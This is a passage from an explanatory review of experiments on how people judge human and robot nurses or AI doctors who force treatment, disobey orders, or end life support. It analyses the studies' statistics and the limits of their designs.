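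Additional versions could separate these explanations, each with both a human and a robot nurse.

| Physician's order | Patient's wish | What the nurse does | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the patient unmedicated | No medicine | Obeys | Respecting a refusal from disobeying |
| Leave the patient unmedicated | No medicine | Forces the medicine | Using force from obeying |
| Keep the breathing mask on | Mask off | Takes it off | Respecting a wish from doing nothing |
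| Keep the breathing mask on | Mask off | Leaves it on | Overriding a wish from using force |
| Give the medicine | No medicine, in voluntary treatment | Forces it or does not | The refusal from the legal order |

If people object to robots using force, the robot should score well below the human in the second version, even though it disobeys the physician. If they value disobedience in itself, the robot's disobedience should offset some of that drop. In the fourth version, the robot overrides the patient without touching anyone, so a gap between robot and human there would suggest that participants care about the patient's wishes and not only about physical force.

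No published experiment seems to have run this full set. Laakasuo and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems in which a care robot overrode a patient, either by repeating a request to take medicine or by giving it forcefully. The study also varied how ill the patient was. People generally found overriding the patient unacceptable, but their ratings depended on both factors. The design can distinguish the effect of mild pressure from that of force, but it can't separate the effect of force from that of obedience.

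The closest evidence on actions and omissions comes from end-of-life care. The University of Turku's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans* describes experiments published in 2025 in which people were less willing to accept an AI's decision to end life support than a human doctor's. The difference disappeared when the decision was to keep life support on, and when the doctor actively ended a patient's life at the patient's request, for instance with a lethal injection. Giving a lethal injection is as much an action as forcing someone to take medicine, so the type of act alone is unlikely to explain why people object to the robot in one case and not the other. The patient's wishes could be the reason, although the euthanasia stories differed from the Helsinki story in many other ways.

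### Possible causes of the asymmetry

An early and influential explanation is that people think machines lack the kind of mind that moral decisions require. The evidence comes from nine studies in Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper, *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. In one, participants read about a child who had been injured by a car and was likely to be paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but had a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody could reach his parents. Either a doctor or an autonomous computer decided to operate, and the child died. Participants rated how permissible it was for the doctor or computer to make the decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. The doctor scored 2.81 and the computer 1.91. When another group read that the child recovered, both ratings were higher, but the doctor still scored above the computer, at 3.43 against 2.71.

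Bigman and Gray also asked participants to rate how far each decision-maker could think and plan, which they call agency, and how far it could feel, which they call experience. Low ratings on both statistically accounted for the computer's disadvantage when Jason died, but only low agency ratings did when he recovered. This analysis can't prove that perceived mind causes the aversion, because the researchers measured people's beliefs about the machine without controlling them. They did try to change one belief by giving HealthComp an expressive voice and having it describe its emotions. Participants rated this version's capacity for experience higher (1.95 against 1.14), but did not find it significantly more permissible as a decision-maker (2.43 against 2.29).

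Their questions were about authority, such as whether it was appropriate for the computer to make the decision and whether it should be forbidden from doing so. They did not ask whether operating on Jason was right, and the computer never decided against it. If a lack of mind made people think worse of any decision a machine makes, the Helsinki robot should also have lost approval for leaving the patient alone, but in Study 2 it did not. A narrower version of the idea might still hold, in which people think that using force on someone requires an ability to notice and care about distress, while leaving them alone doesn't. Laakasuo and colleagues asked participants in Study 2 about the nurse's mind but did not report the answers in the paper.

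Bigman and Gray also asked people to choose between a doctor with a 75% success rate and a computer with the same rate, and only 7% chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when separate groups rated a single decision-maker, a success rate of 95% instead of 75% made no significant difference. A quality that matters a great deal in a direct comparison can apparently go unnoticed when people see only one option, as every participant in the Helsinki experiments did.

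A related explanation is that people doubt the robot's competence. According to the University of Turku, people saw humans as more competent than AI at making end-of-life decisions. In the Helsinki experiments, the gap for forced medication remained even when the story described the robot as precise and admired by its colleagues, so a poor opinion of its work probably isn't the whole cause. Participants could still think a robot is excellent at routine tasks but unable to tell when force is justified.

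People may also apply different moral rules to robots. In Malle and Scheutz's first coal-mine experiment, which used neutral wording, participants blamed a human more for diverting the train and killing one miner (an average of 47.9) than for letting four die (27.8). They blamed a mechanical-looking robot less for diverting the train (24.0) than for doing nothing (31.4). The researchers suggest that people picture such a robot as more rational, and so blame it less for sacrificing one life to save several. The pattern of blame for a human-looking robot or a stationary AI resembled that for the human. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) summarises the wider literature similarly, reporting that people blame humans more for harmful action and robots more for harmful inaction, and that this difference weakens when the machine looks more human.

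Judgements of the nursing robot don't fit this pattern. People were not more lenient towards the robot that forced the medicine, or harsher on the one that did nothing, as they should have been if they generally excused robots for harmful actions that serve a greater good. This may be because the robot in the coal mine harms one person to save others, while the robot in the hospital uses force on the person it is supposed to be helping.

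*Innocence over utilitarianism* also suggests that people do not always expect robots to maximise the number of lives saved. Its eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, used a rescue dilemma in which doing nothing was not an option. People judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent victim of an accident than for rescuing two people who had caused it. What people want from robots seems to depend on the choices in the scenario, and forced medication adds a choice that the trolley and rescue cases lack, because the patient can refuse.

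Other results complicate all of these explanations. *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (Hedrih, 2023) describes three experiments with Chinese undergraduates by Yuyan Zhang and colleagues. In one, 195 students considered a trolley dilemma and judged an AI less moral than a human and blamed it more, whether or not it diverted the trolley. In another, 194 students read about pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and they objected to the push equally whether a human or an AI did it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the push provokes a strong emotional reaction that draws attention away from the agent. Holding down a struggling patient is more like pushing someone than pulling a switch, so if this is right, the human and robot nurses should have received similar scores for it.

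A third experiment, with 236 students, found no difference between human and AI in judgements of morality or wrongness, but participants considered it less permissible and more blameworthy for an AI to divert the trolley than for a human to do so. Whether people judge humans and AI differently can therefore depend on which question researchers ask, and the Helsinki average combines several questions.

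Recent work is just as divided. In the first experiment of *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (2025), participants reported more anger, shame and fear, and less sympathy, towards an AI than towards a human driver. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) cites research on real-life situations in which people judged a human's harmful act more wrong, blameworthy and intentional than the same act by an AI. It attributes this to people seeing AI as a tool and blaming its designers instead.

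The wording may also contribute to the gap. The robot "calculates" while the human nurse "decides", and "calculates" may sound colder when the nurse holds the patient down but not when the nurse leaves the patient alone. That would lower the robot's score mainly in the ending where it uses force, which is where the gap appears. Swapping the two verbs in an otherwise unchanged story would be an easy way to test this.

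## How the stakes and the outcome change the judgement

Changing what the patient stands to lose could shift people's approval much more than changing a verb in the Helsinki story might, since refusing a drug may lead to an uncomfortable week for one patient and death for another. Researchers have varied the stakes in several ways, and the results depend on which kind of stakes they varied.

### Illness, necessity and outcome

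"Stakes" can mean how ill the patient is or will become, how necessary the treatment is, or what happens to the patient afterwards. Illness and necessity are easy to confuse. Someone dying of a disease that no drug can slow loses little by refusing one, while someone with an ordinary infection may lose a great deal by refusing an antibiotic. For the decision itself, what matters is how much expected harm the refusal adds:

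added harm = (chance of harm without treatment − chance of harm with it) × size of the harm

Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of dying without a drug and a 38% chance with it. The illness is grave, but refusing the drug raises the risk of death by only two percentage points. If the chances are instead 10% and 0%, the patient is less ill, but refusing raises the risk by ten points, five times as much.

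Unlike the stakes, the outcome is unknown when the nurse has to decide. A patient may survive a reckless decision or die after a sensible one.

The Helsinki story never names the illness, and it leaves unclear whether the medicine is necessary, because the chief physician calls it "imperative" but the nurse has reason to doubt that. Readers who trust the physician will imagine higher stakes than readers who trust the nurse. This could contribute to the difference in how people judge the human and robot nurses, if they trust a robot's database more or less than a human nurse's experience. Laakasuo and colleagues interviewed care-home residents before the experiments, and one, an 83-year-old woman, objected to the robot forcing the medicine because "it wasn't necessary".

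### Dead or unchanged the next day

In Study 4, Laakasuo and colleagues kept the ambiguous illness and medicine and varied only the outcome. They recruited 268 adults (267 in their table of results), including 150 women, at a large public library in central Helsinki. The participants' average age was 32. They read the original story with a sentence added at the end, which said either that the patient died the next day "as a result of a sudden bout of sickness" or that the patient's health was the same as before. The story doesn't connect the death with anything the nurse did. Two nurses, two decisions and two outcomes made eight versions, with about 33 readers each.

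Participants approved of the nurse less when the patient died (F = 20.53, p < 0.001). If the groups were about equal in size, the drop was roughly 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. The drop did not depend significantly on whether the nurse was human or on whether the nurse had used force.

When medication was forced, the patient's death lowered the human nurse's approval score by 0.46 points (p = 0.06) and the robot's by 0.60 (p = 0.03). Chance could easily produce the 0.14-point difference between these drops in groups this small, so the results don't show that people punish robots more for bad outcomes, even though only the robot's drop is statistically significant. The robot also scored below the human both when the patient lived (by 0.56 points) and when the patient died (by 0.70), and approval was lowest for the robot that forced the medication on a patient who then died.

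The paper gives no separate figures for how the patient's death affected judgements of the nurses who withheld the medication. A calculation from the published F values suggests that these nurses' scores fell by about 0.65 points on average, perhaps 0.9 for the human and 0.4 for the robot. The disobeying robot would then score about half a point higher than the disobeying human after a death, which would fit the researchers' remark that participants judged the human nurse's two decisions alike when the patient died. But the interaction needed to establish such a difference was not significant, and two of the *p* values in the table don't match the F values beside them, so a larger experiment is needed to test whether the difference exists.

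### Luck or evidence

Laakasuo and colleagues interpret the drop as moral luck, which means judging a decision by an outcome that the decision-maker did not control. For example, two robots with the same database and the same order might each leave an equally reluctant patient alone. The next day, one patient is unchanged and the other has died from a sickness that neither robot could have foreseen. Anyone who approves of the first robot's decision but condemns the second's is blaming the second robot for bad luck.

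But some participants may have treated the death as evidence. If an unmedicated patient died suddenly, they may have suspected that the physician was right about the drug. If the patient died after a forced dose, they may have suspected the drug or the struggle. The researchers deliberately avoided saying anything about causes, and "a sudden bout of sickness" is consistent with either suspicion. A participant who had such a suspicion could reasonably think less of the decision. Two of the ten statements also concern the patient's interests and health, which gave participants a reason to consider the outcome. If the patient had died in a fire elsewhere in the hospital, the death would not have been evidence about the medicine, and any drop in approval would have been easier to attribute to luck.

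Another limitation of Study 4 is that neither ending shows that the physician was right. When the patient lives, their health is the same as before, so forcing the medicine on them has done no visible good and withholding it has done no visible harm. When the patient dies after being forced to take the medicine, it has failed to save them. When they die without it, the lack of medicine is not clearly the cause.

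The researchers conclude that people judge the robot more harshly for some reason other than believing its decision has more harmful consequences. Their results support only the narrower claim that readers still judge it more harshly when they know how the patient was the next day. Readers could still think a robot is more likely than a nurse to bruise or terrify someone while holding them down, which neither ending mentions.

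Outcomes seem to affect judgements of both authority and conduct. In Bigman and Gray's story of the injured child, participants rated both the doctor and the computer higher as decision-makers when the child recovered, but still rated the doctor above the computer.

### What a robot may do when the illness is worse

The 2020 survey by Vanderelst and Willems, which Laakasuo and colleagues cite, varied the illness directly. Its patient, Annie, doesn't want to take medicine that her doctor has prescribed. Respondents read a description, in everyday language, of the condition she will develop without it. The medicine is therefore clearly necessary, unlike in the Helsinki story, but the doctor has only prescribed it and hasn't ordered the robot to make Annie take it.

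The researchers chose eight non-fatal conditions by disability weight, a measure that runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (a state as bad as death). The weights ranged from 0.003 to 0.778, and the conditions included mild vision impairment, severe neck pain, severe Parkinson's disease, severe depression and acute schizophrenia. For each condition, respondents selected which of 12 robot actions they would permit. Six actions affected Annie's privacy, such as recording her decision or telling a trusted person or a doctor about it. The other six affected her autonomy, from repeating the request to physically restraining her. Laakasuo and colleagues appear to mean this restraint when they describe the robot "administering medicine forcefully". The survey also covered pressure a robot could apply through a connected home, by cutting off entertainment or limiting where the patient can go.

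The researchers kept 223 of the 304 people who completed the questionnaire online, and all 223 were apparently in the United States. Respondents permitted more actions as the condition became worse, and they were more willing to accept intrusions on privacy than on autonomy. For the three most severe conditions, they agreed that the robot could record the refusal or inform somebody. They accepted the robot repeating the request whatever the condition.

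Respondents agreed that the robot should never restrain Annie, even to prevent an episode of acute schizophrenia. The paper is slightly inconsistent, because it also lists restraint among the actions on which people agreed less when the illness was severe. Respondents may have opposed restraint somewhat less as the stakes rose, without coming to accept it.

Survey respondents generally considered doing nothing less acceptable than a mild intervention, and they agreed that doing nothing was unacceptable in the case of acute schizophrenia. The Helsinki story has no middle course between obeying the physician and leaving the patient alone. People who approve of the robot's disobedience when the drug is dispensable might disapprove if the illness were serious and the robot just went on to the next bed.

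Before this part of the survey, respondents ranked the actions by how far they violated privacy or autonomy. Agreement between their rankings, measured by Kendall's W (0 for no agreement, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.64 for autonomy and only 0.37 for privacy. For about half of the combinations of action and condition, at least three-quarters of respondents agreed on whether the action was permissible. Much of the remaining disagreement concerned strong measures against severe illness, where a hospital would most need guidance.

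Severity may not be the only reason people accepted more pressure for the worst conditions. Two of the three, acute schizophrenia and severe depression, can affect a person's capacity to decide about treatment. Some respondents may have accepted more pressure because they doubted that Annie's refusal was well considered. The third, severe Parkinson's disease, raises that doubt less obviously, but answers followed a similar pattern, so doubts about capacity probably don't explain everything.

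Each respondent also saw all eight conditions, which makes differences in severity easier to notice than in the Helsinki experiments. Since every story was about a robot, the survey can't show whether people would allow a human nurse to do more than a robot.

### Switching off life support

The best evidence on life-and-death stakes comes from *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues, 2025), which reports eight experiments with 5,837 participants in total. In the main story, set in 2051, a man has been in a coma for five years after a traffic accident. A human or robot doctor concludes that he will most likely never regain consciousness, then either turns off the ventilator that keeps him alive or leaves it on. Participants rated six statements about the decision from 1 to 7, so their scores aren't directly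 comparable with those on the ten-item Helsinki scale.

The first experiment had 628 English-speaking participants and the second had 301 Czech speakers. In both, people approved of switching off the ventilator more than of keeping it on, and they approved more when a human switched it off than when a robot did. When the ventilator stayed on, approval of the human and the robot did not differ significantly. Later experiments had more complicated results, as the table shows.

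| Doctor's decision | Participants | Human's lead over robot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off, patient in a coma | 628, English-speaking | 0.76 | 0.48 to 1.04 |
| Switch off, patient in a coma | 301, Czech-speaking | 0.52 | 0.14 to 0.90 |
| Switch off, both doctors highly competent | 1,089 in the whole experiment | 0.15 | −0.07 to 0.37 |
| Keep on, both doctors highly competent | as above | 0.47 | 0.24 to 0.71 |
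| Remove respirator at a conscious patient's request | 830 in the whole experiment | 0.29 | −0.11 to 0.70 |

The researchers then tested new versions in which a senior physician or an AI system recommended switching off the ventilator, and a junior physician or a robot re-examined the recommendation and made the decision. Among 285 Finnish speakers, an all-human team scored 0.57 points higher than the average of two teams that included an AI. Among 401 English speakers, the difference was 0.77. One of the two teams that included an AI had an AI adviser and a human decision-maker, so leaving the final decision to a human did not remove the objection.

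A further experiment, with 1,154 participants, added the missing combination of a human adviser and a robot decision-maker, and each participant judged both possible endings. Approval of switching off the ventilator fell steadily from the all-human team to the all-machine one. Approval of keeping it on did not depend on who had advised or decided.

The robot lost approval for forced medication in the Helsinki experiments, where that was the less popular decision, and for switching off the ventilator in Andy's case, where that was the more popular one. So people can't simply be penalising robots for choosing the worse option. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that both cases involve a machine violating a person's autonomy. This explanation is less convincing for Andy, because nobody knows what he would have wanted, and keeping him on a ventilator for years might violate his wishes just as much.

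Another proposed explanation is that one kind of mistake is worse than the other. Switching off the ventilator kills a patient who would have woken up, whereas a doctor can later correct the mistake of keeping it on for a patient who never will. People who doubt a robot's prognosis therefore have a reason to prefer that it keep the ventilator on.

Two experiments tested parts of this idea. One described the doctor either as precise and praised by colleagues or as prone to mistakes. When both doctors were competent, the human's lead over the machine for switching off the ventilator shrank to an insignificant 0.15 points, as the explanation predicts. But the human now led by 0.47 points for keeping it on. Perhaps people found it odd for a highly accurate machine to predict no recovery and then carry on as if there were hope. People therefore don't always judge humans and machines alike when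 life support continues.

The other experiment had 1,097 participants and involved only AI doctors, all described as highly competent. The AI gave the accuracy of its past predictions, which varied at random between 77% and 97%. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised approval of switching off by about 0.02 points, or 0.4 across the whole range. That is a small effect for a drop in the error rate from 23% to 3%, though participants had no second machine for comparison. An AI that could explain its method scored 0.21 points higher than one that could not.

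When Laakasuo and colleagues pooled their experiments, humans scored 0.24 standard deviations above the overall average for switching off life support, while decisions involving a machine scored 0.08 below it. For keeping life support on, machines scored slightly higher than humans. The researchers registered all the experiments in advance but call them exploratory because none of their hypotheses held consistently.

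### When the patient asks to die

The experiment with 830 participants is the closest to Lena's case, because the patient is conscious and has made his wishes known. He is elderly and terminally ill, feels that he is suffocating, and repeatedly tells his doctor that he doesn't want to suffer any more. The doctor, named Roger or Roger-X, then does one of four things: he never starts life-prolonging treatment, removes a respirator already in use, relieves the pain with a treatment that also causes death, or ends the patient's life with deep sedation.

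According to the University of Turku and the paper's abstract, such a request removed the difference between human and AI. The detailed results don't support this. Across the four acts, the human doctor scored 0.43 points higher than the robot, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.62. The gap was significant for three of the acts, including sedation to cause death, and was about 0.44 points or more for each. It was not significant for removing the respirator, at 0.29 points.

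The result for the respirator also does not show that people judged the two doctors alike, because its interval includes gaps as large as the one found for the four acts together. The interaction between the type of doctor and the type of act was not significant. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a patient's request makes people indifferent to whether a human or a robot carries it out. The scores here come from five statements, because the researchers dropped a sixth, about what was best for the patient, after finding that answers to it followed a different pattern from the others.

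A patient's wishes may still strongly affect whether people approve of the act itself. Laakasuo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Feltz on euthanasia without AI, in which other features of a case lost most of their influence once the patient had chosen to die. People could strongly favour carrying out a patient's wish and still prefer a human to do it.

### What follows for life-saving treatment

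These experiments suggest that if a robot refuses to force treatment on a seriously ill patient and the patient then dies, approval of the robot will probably fall by around half a point on a seven-point scale. Approval would probably also fall if the robot obeyed and the patient died anyway. When the illness is severe, people are likely to expect the robot to keep asking or to tell somebody, and to object if it does nothing. Most would probably still object to a robot physically restraining a patient whose illness is serious but not fatal.

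It is harder to predict how the robot would compare with a human nurse, because the two main explanations now predict different results. If people object to robots using force, a robot that leaves a dying patient alone should get about as much approval as a human who does the same, as it did in the first Helsinki experiment. If they want robots to avoid irreversible mistakes, it should get less. In Lena's story, leaving the patient unmedicated is the cautious choice because the physician can return the next day and reconsider, but when the treatment would save the patient's life, leaving it out can't be undone.

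The closest evidence is the case in which a doctor never starts treating a terminally ill patient. The robot did what the patient wanted and used no force, but still scored lower than the human. This favours the explanation based on irreversible mistakes, or a more general dislike of machines deciding when people die. But the robot, Roger-X, was itself the doctor and disobeyed nobody. The patient was also already dying, so treatment could only have delayed his death.

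A physician might instead order a robot nurse to give a blood transfusion to an otherwise healthy adult who has refused it, knowing that they will probably die without it. In ordinary medicine, a human clinician would have to respect that refusal. None of these experiments has measured whether people would approve of a robot that disobeyed the order and let the patient die.

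## The robot's role, its record and the source of the order

Every version of the Helsinki story contains an order, and people may give it more or less weight depending on who issued it and who is supposed to carry it out. Laakasuo and colleagues tested whether an order from a machine seems less binding than one from a senior doctor, and whether a nurse with a poor record seems to have less right to ignore either order.

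### A human or an AI physician

The participants in Study 5 were 500 fluent English speakers, 230 of them women, recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. As in earlier studies, the nurse was either a human or a robot, and either forced the medicine on the patient or disobeyed the physician. This time the supervising physician also varied, and was either a human or an advanced AI called Walter. This made eight versions, each read by about 62 people.

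The researchers tested how people judge a robot nurse when no human remains in the chain of command. They found no further drop in approval when the nurse used force on the instructions of an AI rather than a human. Such a drop would be expected if people simply object to machines running medical care. The source of the order mattered mainly when the nurse disobeyed it, with participants approving of disobedience more when the order came from Walter (interaction between physician and decision: F = 4.38, p = 0.03).

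The paper does not report the size of this increase. It comes to about 0.3 points when calculated from the F values, assuming groups of equal size and the same spread of scores as in the other experiments. On the same assumptions, approval of forcing the medicine fell by about 0.1 points when the AI gave the order, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even the interaction is modest evidence, because its F value is only slightly above the significance threshold of about 3.9 and the analysis tested seven effects.

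People may think that an AI has no standing to order forced medication. Finnish law, for example, leaves that decision to a physician, and Walter may not count as one. They may also doubt Walter's diagnosis, which would make the drug seem less necessary. Either doubt should make disobeying Walter look better and obeying look worse. The data are too imprecise to show whether approval of obedience fell, because the true fall could be nearly 0.4 points or zero.

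### A robot that defies another machine

The robot nurse that disobeyed the AI physician received the highest approval in Study 5. Its approval score was 0.66 points above the average of the other three versions in which the nurse disobeyed (F = 7.41, p = 0.006, 95% interval 0.18 to 1.15). Laakasuo and colleagues conclude that people most approve of disobeying an AI physician when the nurse is also a robot.

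The ranking is correct, but the analysis shows no sign that people see something special in one machine defying another. The three-way interaction, which tests whether the pattern for human and robot nurses changes with the type of physician, was close to zero (F = 0.06, p = 0.80). The simpler interaction between nurse and physician was not significant either (F = 0.68).

If a robot nurse scored 0.4 points higher than a human nurse for disobeying, and either nurse scored 0.3 points higher for disobeying an AI, the robot nurse that disobeyed an AI would score highest even without an interaction. These numbers are invented, but both are close to the estimates from the published F values.

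| Invented average approval of disobedience | Human physician | AI physician |
|---|---|---|
| Human nurse | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Robot nurse | 5.4 | 5.7 |

The robot that disobeys the AI scores 5.7, nearly half a point above the average of about 5.2 for the other three. Its score reflects two advantages that add together, one for being a robot and one for disobeying an AI. The robot's lead over the human is 0.4 points with either physician. If the combination had an effect of its own, that lead would be larger in the right-hand column than in the left.

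The published lead of 0.66 points may also be too high. If scores varied as much as in the other experiments, an F value of 7.41 would correspond to a lead of about 0.44 points, which is the sum of the two advantages. The 1.44-point gap that the paper reports for forced medication in the same study seems similarly inflated.

With 62 readers per version, the study could have missed a half-point change, in either direction, in the gap between the human and robot nurses for forced medication when the physician was an AI. The *p* value of 0.80 therefore does not prove that the physician makes no difference to how people compare the two nurses. The study does support that people object more to the robot's use of force than to the human's, whether the order comes from a human or an AI, so they are not objecting only because a robot is taking instructions from a human or because automation has replaced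 the whole chain.

### Orders to launch a missile

The idea that a chain of command affects judgements of humans and machines differently comes from military research. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017; cited by Laakasuo and colleagues in a 2019 version) reports three survey experiments about a missile strike on a terrorist compound. The strike would endanger a child's life, but cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision was made by a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI.

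Only 72% of participants felt comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and only 51% about the drone. Those who did applied the same standard to the machines as to the pilot, and more than 80% said the agent should launch. The Helsinki scale offered no comparable way to decline, so some of the robot's low scores could come from people who would rather not have judged it.

Participants agreed on what the agent should do, but they assigned blame differently once they knew what it had done. According to Laakasuo and colleagues, the agents acted under orders from human superiors, and participants blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it. They blamed the machine less than the pilot for cancelling. The difference shrank when both the human and the machine were free to decide.

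Malle and colleagues attribute this to people's assumptions about how far each agent belongs to a social structure. A human pilot belongs to a military hierarchy, with superiors who share responsibility for a launch and expect obedience. This helps justify launching and makes cancelling look like a breach of duty. People less readily see a machine as part of such a hierarchy, so they see orders as a weaker justification for its launching, and its cancelling as less of a breach of duty.

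Laakasuo and colleagues describe their results as "in line with" these findings in one place and "the opposite" in another, but they are making different comparisons. The results agree on how people judge a robot that disobeys compared with a human who disobeys. People blamed the machine less than the pilot for disobeying, and they approved most of the robot nurse that defied Walter. The results differ on how people judge a human who disobeys compared with one who obeys, because people expected the pilot to follow orders but approved of the human nurse for defying them.

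The claimed agreement holds only if the disobeying robot scores above the disobeying human. In Study 5, it does so only in the figures reconstructed from the F values. The disagreement comes right after a passage about the AI physician, so it is easy to misread as a conflict over who gives the order. The military experiments can't conflict with Study 5 on that point, because no machine gave orders in them.

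The results of the two sets of experiments may not conflict on obedience either. More than 80% of participants in the military experiments thought the agent should launch, so a pilot who cancelled went against both the commanders and most participants. The nurse who disobeyed did what most participants in Study 5 preferred. In both cases, people could be judging disobedience by whether they think the order is good. Separating this explanation from a special respect for military hierarchy would require testing a strike that most people oppose, or a drug that most people agree the patient needs.

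### Why an order might excuse a nurse but not a robot

The military explanation fits the Helsinki results better than the phrase "the opposite" suggests. If an order partly excuses a human nurse who uses force but does little to excuse a robot, the robot should score below the human for forced medication, as it did in every experiment. If disobeying counts against the human more than the robot, the robot should also score above her when both disobey. That seems to have happened in Studies 3B and 5, though not in Studies 2 and 3.

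Malle and Scheutz (2021) put more weight on imagination in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, a later summary of this research. People readily supply reasons for a human's decision because they can imagine having to make it. They can't imagine what the situation is like for a machine, so they don't justify its decision in the same way unless the machine communicates a justification. A reader may picture Lena hesitating at the bedside, with a senior doctor insisting and a patient who might get worse, but may picture nothing similar when Lena-X "calculates".

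Laakasuo and colleagues interviewed a 73-year-old woman in a care home who gave a more practical reason for preferring a human nurse. A human could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant, though the nurse in the story never does. On this view, belonging to a hospital hierarchy gives a nurse an excuse for following an order but also a way to question it, which might give a patient some protection.

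Study 5 tests the explanation only indirectly. If a human doctor's authority excuses Lena, an AI's order should excuse her less, and her ratings should exceed the robot's by less. The study detected no such change, but it could have missed a change of half a point, and readers may have thought that Walter was speaking for the hospital anyway. A more direct test, which none of the Helsinki experiments included, would remove the order and leave the human or robot nurse to decide alone whether to use force.

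Laakasuo and colleagues mention another explanation for the military results: people think computers make better decisions and so accept whatever an AI decides. That would explain why people judged a machine leniently when it cancelled a strike, but not why they approved of the robot less than the human for the same use of force in the hospital.

### Nurses with good and bad records

Study 3 tested whether a nurse's record affects how acceptable people find the nurse's disobedience. The researchers recruited 1,200 people on Prolific and kept 981 after excluding those who failed attention or comprehension checks or did not report native-level English. They added a short description of the nurse's recent work. The competent nurse performed tasks "with great precision" and was praised by colleagues. The error-prone nurse made constant mistakes, and colleagues thought the nurse lacked the ability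 to do the job.

Participants approved less of an error-prone nurse, human or robot, whatever the nurse did. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for the drop, 0.65 and 1.1 points. The drop did not differ significantly between humans and robots (F = 1.33), which conflicts with the paper's summary that competence and likeability matter for judgements of humans "but not for evaluations of decisions by robots".

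The paper's summary fits a narrower result about which decision participants preferred. They approved of obedience more than disobedience for the error-prone human, by 0.35 points (p = 0.012), but preferred disobedience for the competent one. Their preference did not reverse in this way for the robot. The paper reports only the 0.35 difference, but the others can be estimated from its F values if the groups were about equal in size.

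| Nurse in Study 3 | Approval of disobeying minus approval of obeying |
|---|---|
| Competent human | about +0.6 |
| Error-prone human | −0.35 |
| Competent robot | about +1.0 |
| Error-prone robot | about +0.6 |

A bad record therefore seems to have weakened participants' preference for disobedience, by nearly a full point for the human nurse and about 0.4 points for the robot. The preference was weaker for the human to begin with, so it became a preference for obedience, while participants still preferred the robot to disobey. It is uncertain whether the record mattered more for the human. The three-way interaction that tests this has an F value of 3.70, just below the significance threshold of about 3.85, although the paper reports the *p* value as 0.05 and treats it as significant.

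In Study 3, the human and robot nurses who disobeyed scored the same on average. By the same calculation, the competent human scored about 0.2 points higher than the competent robot, and the error-prone robot scored about 0.2 points higher than the error-prone human. Neither difference would be significant by itself.

It makes sense to want an error-prone nurse to follow orders. The case for disobeying rests on the nurse's belief that the patient can do without the drug, and a nurse who constantly makes mistakes may be wrong about that. Laakasuo and colleagues similarly suggest that people find such a nurse's decisions less reliable and prefer that she defer to a senior colleague.

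They say it is unclear why the robot differs, but the wording suggests two possible reasons. First, the robot's doubt about the drug comes from a medical database, which may be sound even if the robot drops things or visits the wrong ward. Second, an imprecise robot would be dangerous when holding a patient down, which gives readers another reason to prefer that it use no force. The description mentions mistakes at work but doesn't specify them, so readers could have imagined either clumsiness or bad judgement. Testing a version that specified one or the other would show which matters.

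### Liked and disliked nurses

Study 3B, reported in an appendix, instead varied how popular the human or robot was. Its 403 participants, 315 of them women, were recruited through Finnish student unions and had an average age of 26. The liked human nurse was never late and worked overtime when necessary. The disliked one was sometimes late and did not want to work overtime. Colleagues either admired the robot's long battery life and operating system or found the robot annoying because it constantly needed recharging and updates.

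Participants had no overall preference for disobedience in this experiment (F = 1.59, p = 0.20), unlike in the other four, because they wanted different things from the two nurses. The interaction between the type of nurse and the decision was the largest in the series (F = 45.70). If the groups were about equal in size, participants preferred the robot to disobey by between 0.6 and 0.9 points, and preferred the human to obey by a similar amount.

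So these students generally approved of a human nurse more when she forced the medicine on the patient. Laakasuo and colleagues state in their abstract that people are more accepting of nurses, human or robot, who respect autonomy. Study 3B contradicts this for human nurses but gives no reason to doubt it for robots.

Likeability changed which decision people preferred (F = 5.46, p = 0.02). Participants approved of the disliked human nurse more when she obeyed, much as they had with the error-prone nurse in Study 3. The researchers report no effect of likeability on judgements of the robot, but as in Study 3, the difference between the human and the robot in this respect was not significant (F = 2.97, p = 0.08). They also mention a slight tendency to prefer disobedience in the liked human, which is hard to reconcile with the F values.

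The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the comparison. A nurse who avoids overtime has a fault of character, but a robot with a weak battery has a technical fault, and few people would think worse of its morals for that. Participants also found the story with the badly functioning robot 0.44 points more credible than the one with the well-functioning robot, so they may not have taken the two equally seriously. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that people may be blind to the ethical problems of badly implemented technology, but the data don't establish this because the descriptions differ so much.

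### A robot's face

A robot's appearance might affect judgements the way a person's reputation does. Lukin tested this in the second experiment of her thesis with 214 participants, most of them from Finnish university mailing lists and Facebook groups about technology. Everyone read a story about a robot nurse, with a picture of the face of Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Lukin had altered the picture to make the face cute, moderately cute or not cute, using features such as large eyes and a high forehead.

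Participants again preferred the robot that respected the patient's refusal (F = 4.93, p < 0.05), but the robot's face made no significant difference (F = 1.13). The test was not strong, because the picture was at the top of the page and out of sight once participants scrolled down to the questions. Two participants said they had not at first connected it with the robot in the story, and Lukin never asked participants how cute they found the robot. The experiment does not support the worry that a cute robot would be judged less harshly for using force, but it can't rule it out.

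### Whose robot it is

Because Lena-X works for a hospital, readers may assume that it should obey the hospital's doctors, whereas a robot that a patient has bought might seem to owe obedience to the patient. The only direct evidence on this is an early opinion poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank on robot design and policy. Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports the results from 325 responses.

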